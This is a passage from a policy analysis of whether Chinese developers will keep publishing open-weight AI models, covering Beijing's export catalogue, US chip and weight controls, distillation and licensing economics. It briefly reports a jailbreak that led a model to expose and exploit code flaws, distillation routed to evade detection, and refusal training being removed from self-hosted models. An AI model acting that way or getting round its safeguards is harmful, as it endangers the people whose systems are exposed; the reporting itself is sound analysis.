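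Even then, he expects officials to act later than many people assume. China was already very vulnerable to American sabotage and espionage, so a stronger open model would change the form of that threat more than its size. Attackers also need skill and computing power. The team that used Mythos to find the flaws was expert and had Anthropic's resources, and Webster is unsure how many groups are able and motivated to attack China and lack only a better open model.

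A demonstration that a model could help someone make a pathogen might also alarm China's leaders. But officials could respond by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or to train the model to refuse such requests. Because Chinese models trail American ones, officials can also watch what happens to American companies first and block a release if they don't like what they see.

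### The case for expecting an order anyway

The most direct argument against Webster's view comes from a Lawfare article, which predicts that Chinese regulators will eventually rein in very capable open models. It argues that people will use these models for "all sorts of hacking", that some of this will embarrass the Party, and that the Party will not tolerate the political risk. By this argument, an attack outside China, such as on a hospital in Europe or a bank in Brazil, would be enough if investigators traced it to a Chinese model. The restrictions could also come early. The American and British evaluation found Kimi K3 roughly level with the best American models of six months before, so the gap that Webster regards as a warning period may be short.

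Webster accepts that such an attack could damage China's reputation, so the two sides differ mainly over how much help an attacker gets from the model alone. His point about the expert team behind Mythos will weaken as models do more of the work. If a moderately skilled criminal with rented computers could do what that team did, many more people could cause the kind of incident Lawfare expects.

A second argument is that a government may restrict a technology simply to keep an advantage, whereas Webster asks which dangers would make officials give up the benefits of openness. Recent changes to the catalogue fit this motive. In July 2025 the ministries added several battery-making technologies, which the translator of that edition interpreted in a note as a sign that China was confident it led the world in batteries. The October draft adds solar manufacturing, another industry that China dominates.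 Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times article *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China, which once relied on importing technology, now also exports it and had to prevent the outflow of core technologies.

Language models don't fit that pattern yet, because the best ones are American. While Chinese models trail, releasing their weights takes customers from American companies and gives American researchers fairly little they don't already have. If a Chinese model took a clear lead, releasing its weights would give the best model to everyone, including the US government. An order to close therefore seems more likely the further Chinese developers get ahead. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, an article in The Wire China, reports that within a day of its launch, Kimi K3 overtook Claude Fable 5 on one popular ranking of models for building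 web pages, though one ranking doesn't establish a general lead.

The October draft also makes an order easier to carry out. Yuyuan Tantian explained that registration lets officials learn of companies' export plans in advance. Once the catalogue is final, the ministries will have a definition of a large model, a licensing channel and some experience of using it. The spokesperson said the ministries would keep adjusting the list and remove technologies that were no longer advanced, but they could also tighten it.

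However, the government has had several chances to restrict open weights and has so far chosen not to. The same CCTV-linked post even defended them on safety grounds, arguing that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so open weights let many more institutions look for dangers. State media would be unlikely to publish that argument if a general ban were close. Still, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) warned that there was no guarantee the government's support would continue. A ban on releasing the few most capable models seems much more plausible than an order to stop publishing altogether, and it would have nearly the same effect on the open frontier.

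### Evidence that would settle the question

The first thing to look for is the final version of the catalogue. If new open-weight releases keep their automatic licence, the sceptics will have been right about this round of rule-making. If the ministries drop the automatic licence, or ban the export of any model above a certain capability, Beijing will have given itself the power to stop the release of the most capable open-weight models by refusing a licence.

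A mandatory review before release would be nearly as clear a sign, as long as officials could refuse approval. The current registration process is not such a review, but it would start to work like one if registering large models began to take months, or if a company registered a model and then never published it.

A private instruction would be harder to detect. The best sign would be a developer holding back a flagship with no commercial reason. Alibaba and Z.ai are possible cases. Reuters reported that both were at the Commerce Ministry talks, and in early December 2026 they were the two leading releasers whose newest flagships had no public weights. Reuters did not name Moonshot or DeepSeek among the companies present, and both published models in the autumn.

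That pattern is suggestive, but it has ordinary explanations. Alibaba has a cloud business to protect, and it promised open weights for Qwen3.8-Max less than two weeks after the Reuters report. Z.ai has attributed its wait to a safety assessment, and the weights of its previous model, GLM-5.3, also came late. An order aimed at the most capable models should also have held back Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked second in the world when it launched.

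Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, will be a better test of whether Beijing is ordering developers to close, because its planned size would put it over the draft's threshold. Z.ai has no large cloud business to protect, and its founder has promised "radical openness". If Z.ai completed the model's safety assessment but kept the weights private without giving a reason, an instruction from Beijing would become a much more likely explanation.

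## The case that American export controls will end or slow open releases

American measures, rather than Beijing's, may be delaying GLM-5.5. Z.ai planned to launch the model in November 2026 but missed the date, according to two people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. One of them partly blamed new safeguards at American AI companies and said an American chip rule could delay the launch into 2027.

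People often discuss three American policies together as "export controls". Controls on weights would stop American developers from sending their own models abroad. Controls on chips and computing limit what Chinese developers can train. Limits on use would stop Americans from running Chinese models. In December 2026, only the controls on chips and computing threatened to slow the leading open-weight developers much.

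### Controls on model weights

The United States has written one export control specifically for model weights, and never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a figure also used in one of the tests in China's October draft. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies, but could still have sold foreigners access through an app or an API.

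BIS chose to control weights because they are expensive to train, while a model's design and code are often public or fairly easy to work out. It also argued that a thief could instantly copy stolen weights and send them anywhere.

The rule exempted open-weight models. BIS described this as its general practice and cited a July 2024 report from another Commerce Department agency, which had found too little evidence to justify restricting these models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. It did, but removing the exemption would have had little effect on DeepSeek or Alibaba, which train their models in China.

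Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months, although many accounts treat the announcement as its end. BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced the new chip rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

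A more general exemption protects open weights whether or not an entry like 4E091 exists. American export regulations do not apply to most technology and software that is "published", meaning available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website is enough. The exemption exists partly because a licence requirement cannot stop an adversary from getting something anyone can download, and partly for constitutional reasons. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won rulings that encryption source code is protected speech, before the government relaxed the rules he was challenging. That argument is harder to make for weights, because no one reads them and a court might see them as closer to a machine than to a text.

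To control open weights, BIS would have to change this exemption so that export law still applied to weights after publication. It made a similar change in 2020 for files that let a 3D printer make a gun, which the regulations now cover even when someone has posted them online. If BIS did the same for model weights, the developer would have to identify every downloader, which an article in Just Security argues would destroy "the core of open access". In practice, the developer would need permission before uploading the weights.

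Such a change could also affect Chinese models. American export law covers items located in the United States wherever they were made, so Hugging Face might need licences to let foreigners download Moonshot's Kimi or Z.ai's GLM from its American servers. The two developers could still publish by moving their files to ModelScope in China, though this would be inconvenient.

### The June 2026 order and American open releases

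The US government has shown that it can restrict a model without writing a new rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement (quoted in Willison 2026, *Statement on the US government directive*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

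The letter arrived three days after the models' launch, according to Digital Applied (2026). The law firm Steptoe traces the order to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one.

The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the reversal shows how hard it is to restrict one company's model while others offer similar capabilities. But officials got a stronger safety filter in less than three weeks, so they may regard the order as a success.

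The legal basis was shaky. When an American company's model answers a foreigner's question, the company does not send the weights anywhere, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether the answer counts as an export. Anthropic complied within hours, so no court had to decide the question.

The same approach would fail with an open-weight model after its release. Anthropic could turn its models off, add a filter and turn them on again, but no developer can do that to downloaded copies. By then, the exemption for published information would also cover the model's weights. Officials with the same worry would therefore have to act before the weights were published.

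Until a developer uploads its weights, the file is unpublished technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could send a letter requiring a licence to export it. The developer could reply that uploading the file to a public site makes it exempt. It might win in court, but most AI companies depend on the government for contracts or chip licences and would probably rather delay the release than sue. OpenAI accepted a similar limit when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol to around 20 organisations that the White House had approved, according to Steptoe. A limit like that would rule out an open release, because anyone can download open weights.

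An American company that wanted to publish a model as capable as Fable 5 would therefore take a considerable risk. That risk has little effect on today's open frontier, which is mostly Chinese, but it could prevent an American developer from taking over if the Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models. According to another article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

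### The November rule on overseas data centres

Chinese developers have needed American-designed chips since before the first controls of October 2022, and they found ways to keep using them. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or their subsidiaries abroad. Chinese developers usually got round this by renting chips that data centres in Malaysia or Thailand had bought, and using them over the internet.

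The White House accused Moonshot of illegally using Nvidia chips for Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a July 2026 post that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) described the post and reported that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation, according to Stan (2026). Whether or not their use was legal, foreign chips do seem to have mattered. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing K3.

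The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end large rentals. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

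The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

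A cluster of that size is useful for experiments and for serving customers, but it is far too small to train a flagship model. Suppose a developer wanted to train a base model with 104 billion active parameters, the same number as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Suppose also that it used 30 trillion training tokens, which is within the range that Chinese developers reported in 2025. By the usual rule of thumb, training would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic would need about two years.

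Splitting the work between sites may not avoid the limit, because it applies to the combined total for "linked" data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, these are facilities networked to share resources and work as a unit. A developer could still rent small clusters from unconnected companies and use them to answer customers' requests or generate practice data for post-training. But training a large base model needs thousands of chips in constant communication.

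The rule applies worldwide and adds a broader licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempts many American-owned operations there. By late November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for more capacity in Europe, but a European data centre will need a licence for new American chips if it serves Chinese customers above the threshold.

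Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they keep serving them without one, they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about earlier rentals can be contested, so an operator might challenge them. But most operators need future shipments of chips more than they need a Chinese customer. The Business Times has reported that Asian data centres were already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

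BIS could still grant licences, and it is taking comments on the rule until 19 January. American chip policy has also reversed before. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for certain chips for China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

### Delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said the computing rule could push that into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Only days earlier, Z.ai's management had publicly discussed a December launch. A delay would also make GLM-5.5 a weaker test of Beijing's intentions, since outsiders cannot judge from an unfinished model whether officials would let the company publish it.

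Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but sources told Reuters that the company expects this gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so in that case Kimi K4 might not arrive until the middle of 2027. The wait should be shorter if BIS licenses some data centres or Moonshot keeps some of its capacity in other ways.

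These accounts come from unnamed people, and Chinese companies have a motive to blame Washington for missed deadlines. Still, Z.ai is a listed company, and its investors will not welcome a delay to its flagship model. The forecasts are also plausible given the size of the clusters that developers are losing.

Both companies would keep improving their models during the wait. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on its existing base and says a new design lets the model perform comparably to models three or four times its size. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which also reuses an existing base, just over three months after K3. Such improvements need less computing than training a new base model, but presumably each base can be improved only so far.

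For a business that builds on open models, a longer interval mostly means waiting longer for an upgrade while keeping the same rights and supplier.

### Measures against distillation

Chinese developers have also saved time and money through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples or having a weaker model find good solutions by trial and error.

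Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, and of using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Fable 5 launched on 9 June, went offline three days later, and returned around the beginning of July, so the public had access to it for less than three weeks before Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. In that time, Fable could have helped with the last stages of post-training, but it could not have shaped a base model of K3's size. Moonshot could have used older American models for longer.

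OpenAI and Anthropic stepped up their defences in September 2026, according to Cornelißen's account of reporting by The Information. They gave worse answers to suspicious requests or passed them to weaker models. Chinese researchers also suspected them of watermarking the text with hidden statistical patterns, which could later show that another model had trained on it. One of Reuters' sources partly attributed GLM-5.5's delay to these safeguards, and the delay came before the chip rule had had much time to work.

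Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that if American companies stopped distillation completely, Chinese models might trail by nine months rather than three to six. The companies are unlikely to stop it completely, since a distiller can use many accounts and hide its requests among those of ordinary customers. The estimate is an informed guess, because no one outside these companies knows how much of a model's ability comes from distillation.

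Losing access to American models could make open weights more valuable within China. Chinese developers can openly distil one another's published models, so each would have more to gain if the others kept publishing. But a developer that had built good training data itself would also have more reason to keep rivals from distilling its models.

### Limits on using Chinese models in the United States

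The first government bans covered DeepSeek's app and website, which send users' data to China. In early 2025 the US Navy, NASA and bureaus of the Commerce Department told staff not to use DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security's procurement order of October 2026 also covered the company's models. In June 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. Earlier that year, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban all imports of Chinese AI.

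Some officials have suggested measures that would affect private companies, including export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. Lawfare describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Many of the signatories profit from open models. Microsoft can rent them out, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

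Bans on government use should hardly affect a Chinese developer's decision to release model weights, because federal agencies were never going to be important customers for Moonshot or Z.ai. A ban aimed at Chinese-run services would favour open weights, because an American company could still run a downloaded model itself.

Making hosts liable for K3's faults would matter more. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would probably drop the model if customers could sue them over it, and Moonshot would lose the use of their computers and the revenue share it was negotiating. It would keep its hosts elsewhere and the American companies that run K3 privately, but most of those companies pay it nothing.

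Full sanctions could bar Americans from signing Moonshot's licence and might force Hugging Face to remove Moonshot's files. But the main American sanctions law protects trade in "informational materials", and it is unclear whether weights qualify. Even if the sanctions did cover weights, Moonshot could publish them for the rest of the world. Strict limits would mainly reduce the commercial return from each open release, which would give a company already leaning towards closure more reason to stop releasing weights. Such limits would also shut that company's paid service out of much of the American market, so keeping the weights private would not win back the American customers it lost.

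### Whether a shortage of chips encourages publication

Kyle Chan argues that scarce chips make developers more willing to publish their models and let others host them. If so, American controls might lead to more open releases, and the November rule seems to strengthen this motive. If Moonshot rents a thousand H100s in Singapore to serve its own customers, the chip supplier needs a licence. But when a Singaporean company downloads K3 and uses the same chips to sell access to its own customers, the computing is apparently not for a Chinese company, though a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot might blur the distinction. Publishing the weights may become the only practical way for a Chinese developer to get its models run on American chips abroad on a large scale.

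When outside companies host an open model, they take over the work of answering customers, but they don't train the developer's next model. Publishing can free some of the developer's own chips, which helps if they are suitable for training, but it cannot replace a large cluster of Nvidia's best chips. The controls can therefore make a developer more willing to publish its models while reducing how many it can train.

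Longer intervals between models also make each one more expensive to give away. At present a rival host can undercut Moonshot on K3 for about six months before the next major model replaces it. If the interval grew to a year, Moonshot would have to rely on a single model for twice as long to earn back its training costs, while competitors sold it too. A company in that position might launch its paid service first and hold back the weights for several months, adding to the delay the chip shortage had already caused.

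Moonshot will probably keep publishing its models because it relies on other companies to host them. Alibaba has its own cloud, so its motive to publish is weaker. Chip limits alone seem unlikely to stop the leading developers from releasing open models, but they could easily halve the rate at which major new ones appear.

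## The case that developers will close to make money

The longer a developer must wait for its next model, the more it has to earn from the current one. People who make this case expect training costs to lead developers to keep their best models private even if chips are plentiful and no government intervenes.

### Training costs and the hosts that do not share them

A developer pays to train a model once, however much access it sells, but the cost of running the model grows with every customer. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* gives the example of a provider that spends 50 cents on computing for each dollar of sales. A host that downloads the weights pays only the running cost, so it could charge 60 cents for the same work and still make a profit. A developer that matched this price would have only 10 cents left towards its next model.

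Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#23)*, write that training costs rise by orders of magnitude every year, and estimate that the total effort behind a strong model costs hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Outside hosting has also grown. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. If Fireworks earned just ten cents per million tokens, a guess far below the list price of Kimi K3, its sales would be about $1.5 billion a year, and a developer that publishes under the MIT licence would get none of that money.

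In China, the cloud businesses of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu sell cheap coding subscriptions that run on open models. According to BestHub, an industry site, these subscriptions undercut the model developers' own services and led to stricter licences.

Lambert argues in *Interconnects* that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, and that most of those that build them do so out of hope, principle or generosity. ChinaTalk similarly forecast in April 2026 that Chinese labs could not afford to give away expensive models.

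Rising costs have not yet reduced the number of open developers. Brand and Lambert found in August 2026 that more companies were training strong models and more were releasing them. Many observers had expected that only a few companies would be able to keep training such models, and Brand and Lambert admit that in 2024 they would have predicted the same for 2026 or 2027. At the start-ups, it is mostly investors who pay for the training.

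### The finances of Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to its prospectus, it had revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024 and lost nearly 3 billion. It spent about seven yuan on research and development for every yuan of sales. Those accounts predate its best-known models, but they show how far it was from covering its costs. Investors nonetheless valued the company at $66 billion in early September 2026, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

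Moonshot's revenue has grown quickly from a small base. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and contracts over a full year, rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). The company raised more than $2 billion from investors in May, about seven times its annual recurring revenue in June.

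In July Moonshot told its investors that it might list within six months, but new Chinese rules meant it first had to unwind its overseas holding structure. It then filed confidentially in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, which cited the Chinese outlet LatePost. China Money Network put the planned fundraising at $3 billion, while Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, put it at $5 billion. Moonshot's losses remain unknown because a confidential filing keeps a company's accounts private at first.

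A funding round under way in September valued Moonshot at $50 billion, about 167 times its recurring revenue in June. The true multiple was probably lower, because Kimi K3 had brought in many customers since then. Investors paying that price are betting on future sales, and they may tolerate free releases as long as revenue keeps growing. But they will eventually expect much more revenue. To be worth $50 billion at 20 times revenue, which is still a high multiple, Moonshot would need $2.5 billion a year, more than eight times the June figure.

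### Meta's closure and reversal

Meta did more than any other company to make open releases normal. Cloutier and colleagues describe its Llama 2, released in 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier. The usual commercial explanation for Meta's openness is that it earns its money from advertising and needs AI for its apps, so it benefits if models become cheap for everyone. Economists call this commoditising a complement. Lambert thinks the strategy is hard to sustain.

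On 8 April 2026, Meta launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, and offered it only as a service (*Introducing Muse Spark*). It later published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of an updated flagship, Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta released those weights on 15 October, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and Meta says it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the promised version. It seems to have been Meta's newest language model at the time. Meta's flagship line had been closed for just over six months.

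By then, Meta had little to lose by publishing, because businesses could already download slightly better models. In August, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3 scored 60, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 and GLM-5.3 scored 60, and all three Chinese models had public weights before Meta's did. (These scores do not seem comparable with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 55 in October, which ranked higher on what must have been a revised scale.) Publishing did let Meta claim the best American open model, which matters to customers who avoid Chinese ones.

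Muse Spark Open came with more conditions than some of Meta's earlier releases. In early September, Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Meta had switched to Apache 2.0, a standard licence about as permissive as MIT. But Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open with "limited commercial terms", under which many developers pay nothing.

Meta's case shows that a company can close its models to make money and, within months, regret it or at least no longer need to keep them closed. It is weaker evidence of what Moonshot or Z.ai would do, because Meta can pay for training out of its advertising profits.

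### Alibaba's one open flagship

Alibaba was never as open with its largest models as its download figures suggest. It started the Max line in January 2025 and for 19 months sold those models, including Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max, only through its own services, while publishing smaller ones. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba also began charging for its coding tool and that the Qwen team had changed leaders. It interprets these moves as an attempt to make money from the best models rather than to reach as many users as possible.

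Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max at the start of August 2026 and published its weights late on 12 August, the first time it had done so for a Max model (凤凰网, *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重*, 2026). The downloadable version is less capable than the paid service. It handles only text, while the hosted model also accepts images and video. It natively reads about 262,000 tokens at once, a limit users can extend, while the hosted model reads a million. Alibaba can therefore advertise an open flagship and still give customers a reason to pay for its own version.

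Like Meta, Alibaba opened its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, when a better open model was already available. Kimi K3 had been public for two weeks, and Brand and Lambert judged that Qwen3.8-Max was behind other models of its size. But Alibaba may have wanted to please officials as much as developers. It made its promise at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, two days after Xi Jinping called for openness there.

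The change lasted one generation, Qwen3.8-Max, and in November Alibaba returned to its normal practice by keeping Qwen4-Max closed. The two companies' decisions suggest that developers who close their best models to make money keep them closed while they think customers will pay, and open them when a free rival makes that unlikely. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, and both have large businesses outside AI. A start-up would need the sales from a closed flagship more, but it would also miss the free publicity from an open one more, as Moonshot found with its first model.

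### Licences that charge or vet large hosts

A developer that wants both publicity and revenue can publish its weights and restrict only the companies that resell access. In 2025 licences were becoming less restrictive. DeepSeek replaced its custom licence with MIT when it released R1, and many other Chinese developers followed with MIT or Apache 2.0. In 2026 the Chinese developers with the strongest models made their licences more restrictive, according to Brand and Lambert.

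| Model | Hosts affected, by revenue over 12 months | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Above $20 million | Separate agreement with Moonshot |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Above $50 million | Separate licence from Alibaba |
| GLM-5.3 | Above $10 billion | Security review by Z.ai |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | None | None beyond the MIT licence |

The licence from Moonshot AI applies to any company in the business of "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access to a model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. The $20 million threshold counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. A company does not need an agreement if it builds K3 into one feature of an app or only passes requests on to another host. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither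 the agreement nor the display requirement applies to K3 accessed through Moonshot or a host it has certified.

Moonshot has tightened its terms in a year. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only the rule about displaying the name (Willison, 2026). Moonshot added the requirement for hosts to sign an agreement when it released K3, while it was preparing to list its shares.

Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8-Max are similar. They set the same thresholds for displaying the model's name, but their rule on separate licences covers coding assistants as well as hosts. Forkast places Alibaba's and Moonshot's models in a new tier of open models whose developers expect a share of the revenue. It contrasts this tier with Meta's Llama, whose licence was free for any company with fewer than 700 million monthly users.

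Z.ai's clause for GLM-5.3 is, at least on paper, about security. A host above the threshold must pass a security review before any commercial use, and Z.ai "reasonably" determines the review's scope and method. The licence mentions no fee. It uses Moonshot's definition of a host almost word for word, but its threshold is so high that the clause affects only hosts owned by very large companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance. A specialist host such as Fireworks could sell GLM-5.3 without asking or paying, so the clause does little to recover lost hosting revenue. But it does allow Z.ai to delay the largest clouds from selling the model, and Z.ai could use that power to negotiate a payment. Brand and Lambert add that the English text leaves "affiliates" undefined, which may put off cautious companies.

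Z.ai published those weights on 25 August, 11 days after the launch and three days before its own deadline, according to *GLM-5.3*. It left the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, the more downloaded of the two, under the MIT license with no extra terms. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times.

Developers under more pressure to earn revenue tend to have stricter licences. Moonshot wants to list, and Z.ai and Alibaba already answer to shareholders. MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in the same month as Z.ai, also requires users above a revenue threshold to sign agreements for its M3 model and prohibits some uses. DeepSeek remains private, under a founder who puts research before profit, and has kept the MIT licence. So far, stock market investors seem to have encouraged stricter licences more than closure.

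These licences are harder to enforce than payment for a service the developer runs itself. Moonshot relies on hosts to count the tokens they sell, and its talks with the American clouds had not yet settled how to audit that count, according to Outlook Business. If a host ignored the licence, Moonshot would have to sue, possibly in a country where it would struggle to win.

A paid agreement also gives Washington more power over the model. Unlike a download, a contract with a Chinese company is plainly a transaction. Interconnected explains that the Commerce Department can prohibit technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries on security grounds, though it has seldom done so. If it used this power against Moonshot, American hosts would have to drop K3, because the clause meant to make the model profitable requires them to have an agreement with the company.

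Customers who use a model through a host can also face limits that people who download it do not. Databricks, an American data company, describes the Kimi models it offers as proprietary and forbids customers from using them to build or distil a competing model. The K3 licence has no such ban. An agreement between a developer and a host can make an open model somewhat closed to the host's customers, even though the weights are still public.

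### Lost hosting revenue against new customers

Publishing a model's weights pays when it brings in more profit than the developer loses to other hosts. Suppose a developer with a closed model sells $100 of access and, as in Stratechery's illustration, spends $50 running it. It then publishes the weights, and customers who account for $40 of those sales move to other hosts. The developer loses $20 of gross profit (profit before the cost of training). It can make up the loss with a share of the hosts' revenue, new customers of its own, or new customers at the hosts.

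| Share of revenue that hosts pay | New sales needed on the developer's own service | Or new sales needed at other hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40 | No amount is enough |
| 10% | $32 | $160 |
| 30% | $16 | $27 |

With a 30% share, the hosts pay $12 on the $40 of business that moved, which leaves the developer $8 short. It can make that up with $16 of new sales at its usual profit, or the hosts can bring in about $27 of new business. Under an MIT licence the hosts pay nothing, so the developer has to replace every dollar of lost business with a dollar of new business on its own service. Publishing therefore has to produce much less growth if the licence lets the developer collect 30%.

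Falling prices could hurt the developer more than losing customers. If cheaper hosts force it to cut its price by 20%, the $60 of business it kept brings in $48 but still costs $30 to serve. Gross profit on those customers falls from $30 to $18, and with a 30% share from hosts, the gap grows from $8 to $20. Most hosts matched Moonshot's price when K3 came out, perhaps because they expected to owe it a share. The cheap coding subscriptions in China suggest that prices can fall when hosts owe nothing.

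Closing a model would not necessarily protect its price, though, because customers can switch to another developer's model. In August, a benchmark task cost 86 cents on Moonshot's K3 and 40 cents on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which scored only three points lower. Since October, any host has been able to download Meta's model, subject to its licence. Moonshot would still have had to compete with that model if it had kept K3 private.

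The calculation also assumes that the developer has enough chips to serve everyone who wants to buy. Moonshot didn't have enough when it launched K3, so it lost little when customers went elsewhere. Alibaba, with its large cloud, is closer to the company in the example.

Outsiders do not know most of the numbers needed to work out whether a real company would make more money by closing. No developer has published the share of its customers that left for other hosts after a release, or the cost of running its flagship model. The 30% is what Moonshot asked of the big American clouds, and the rates it has agreed with smaller platforms are private.

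The number of customers a developer gains by publishing its models is the hardest figure to estimate. Chinese models are heavily used on OpenRouter, which shows wide reach, but a developer may earn nothing when another company hosts its model. Moonshot's recurring revenue tripled between March and June while it was publishing its models, but it was also improving them, and no one can observe what it would have sold if it had kept the weights private.

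Alibaba probably has the best evidence on whether closing is more profitable, since it has sold both open and closed flagships. Three months after publishing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, it withheld those of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max. Its managers may have concluded that the open release did not pay, or that Qwen4-Max was good enough to sell without the publicity an open release brings.

Each closure would also affect the remaining developers' incentives. A company that keeps its flagship private today risks losing customers to free models that are nearly as good, roughly as Meta and Alibaba did before they published theirs. If Moonshot and Z.ai both stopped releasing their flagships, the next company would have more reason to close, because it would face fewer free competitors and could charge more. But developers that still published would get more attention, which might be worth more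 than the higher price to a developer short of customers.

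## The case that safety thresholds will stop a release

A developer that would profit from publishing a model may still decide that it is too dangerous to release. Some developers commit to this in advance by setting a capability threshold in their safety policies. The best test so far came in August 2026, when Z.ai kept GLM-5.3's weights private for two weeks because the model had become unexpectedly good at hacking, and then published them.

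### Testing a model without its safeguards

A downloaded model comes without a host's filters and account bans. Its only safeguards are the refusals its developer trained into it, and users can train those away. NIST, the American standards agency, assessed GLM-5.2 in July and wrote that however well a model resists manipulation, its safeguards "can be circumvented when self-hosted" (NIST, 2026).

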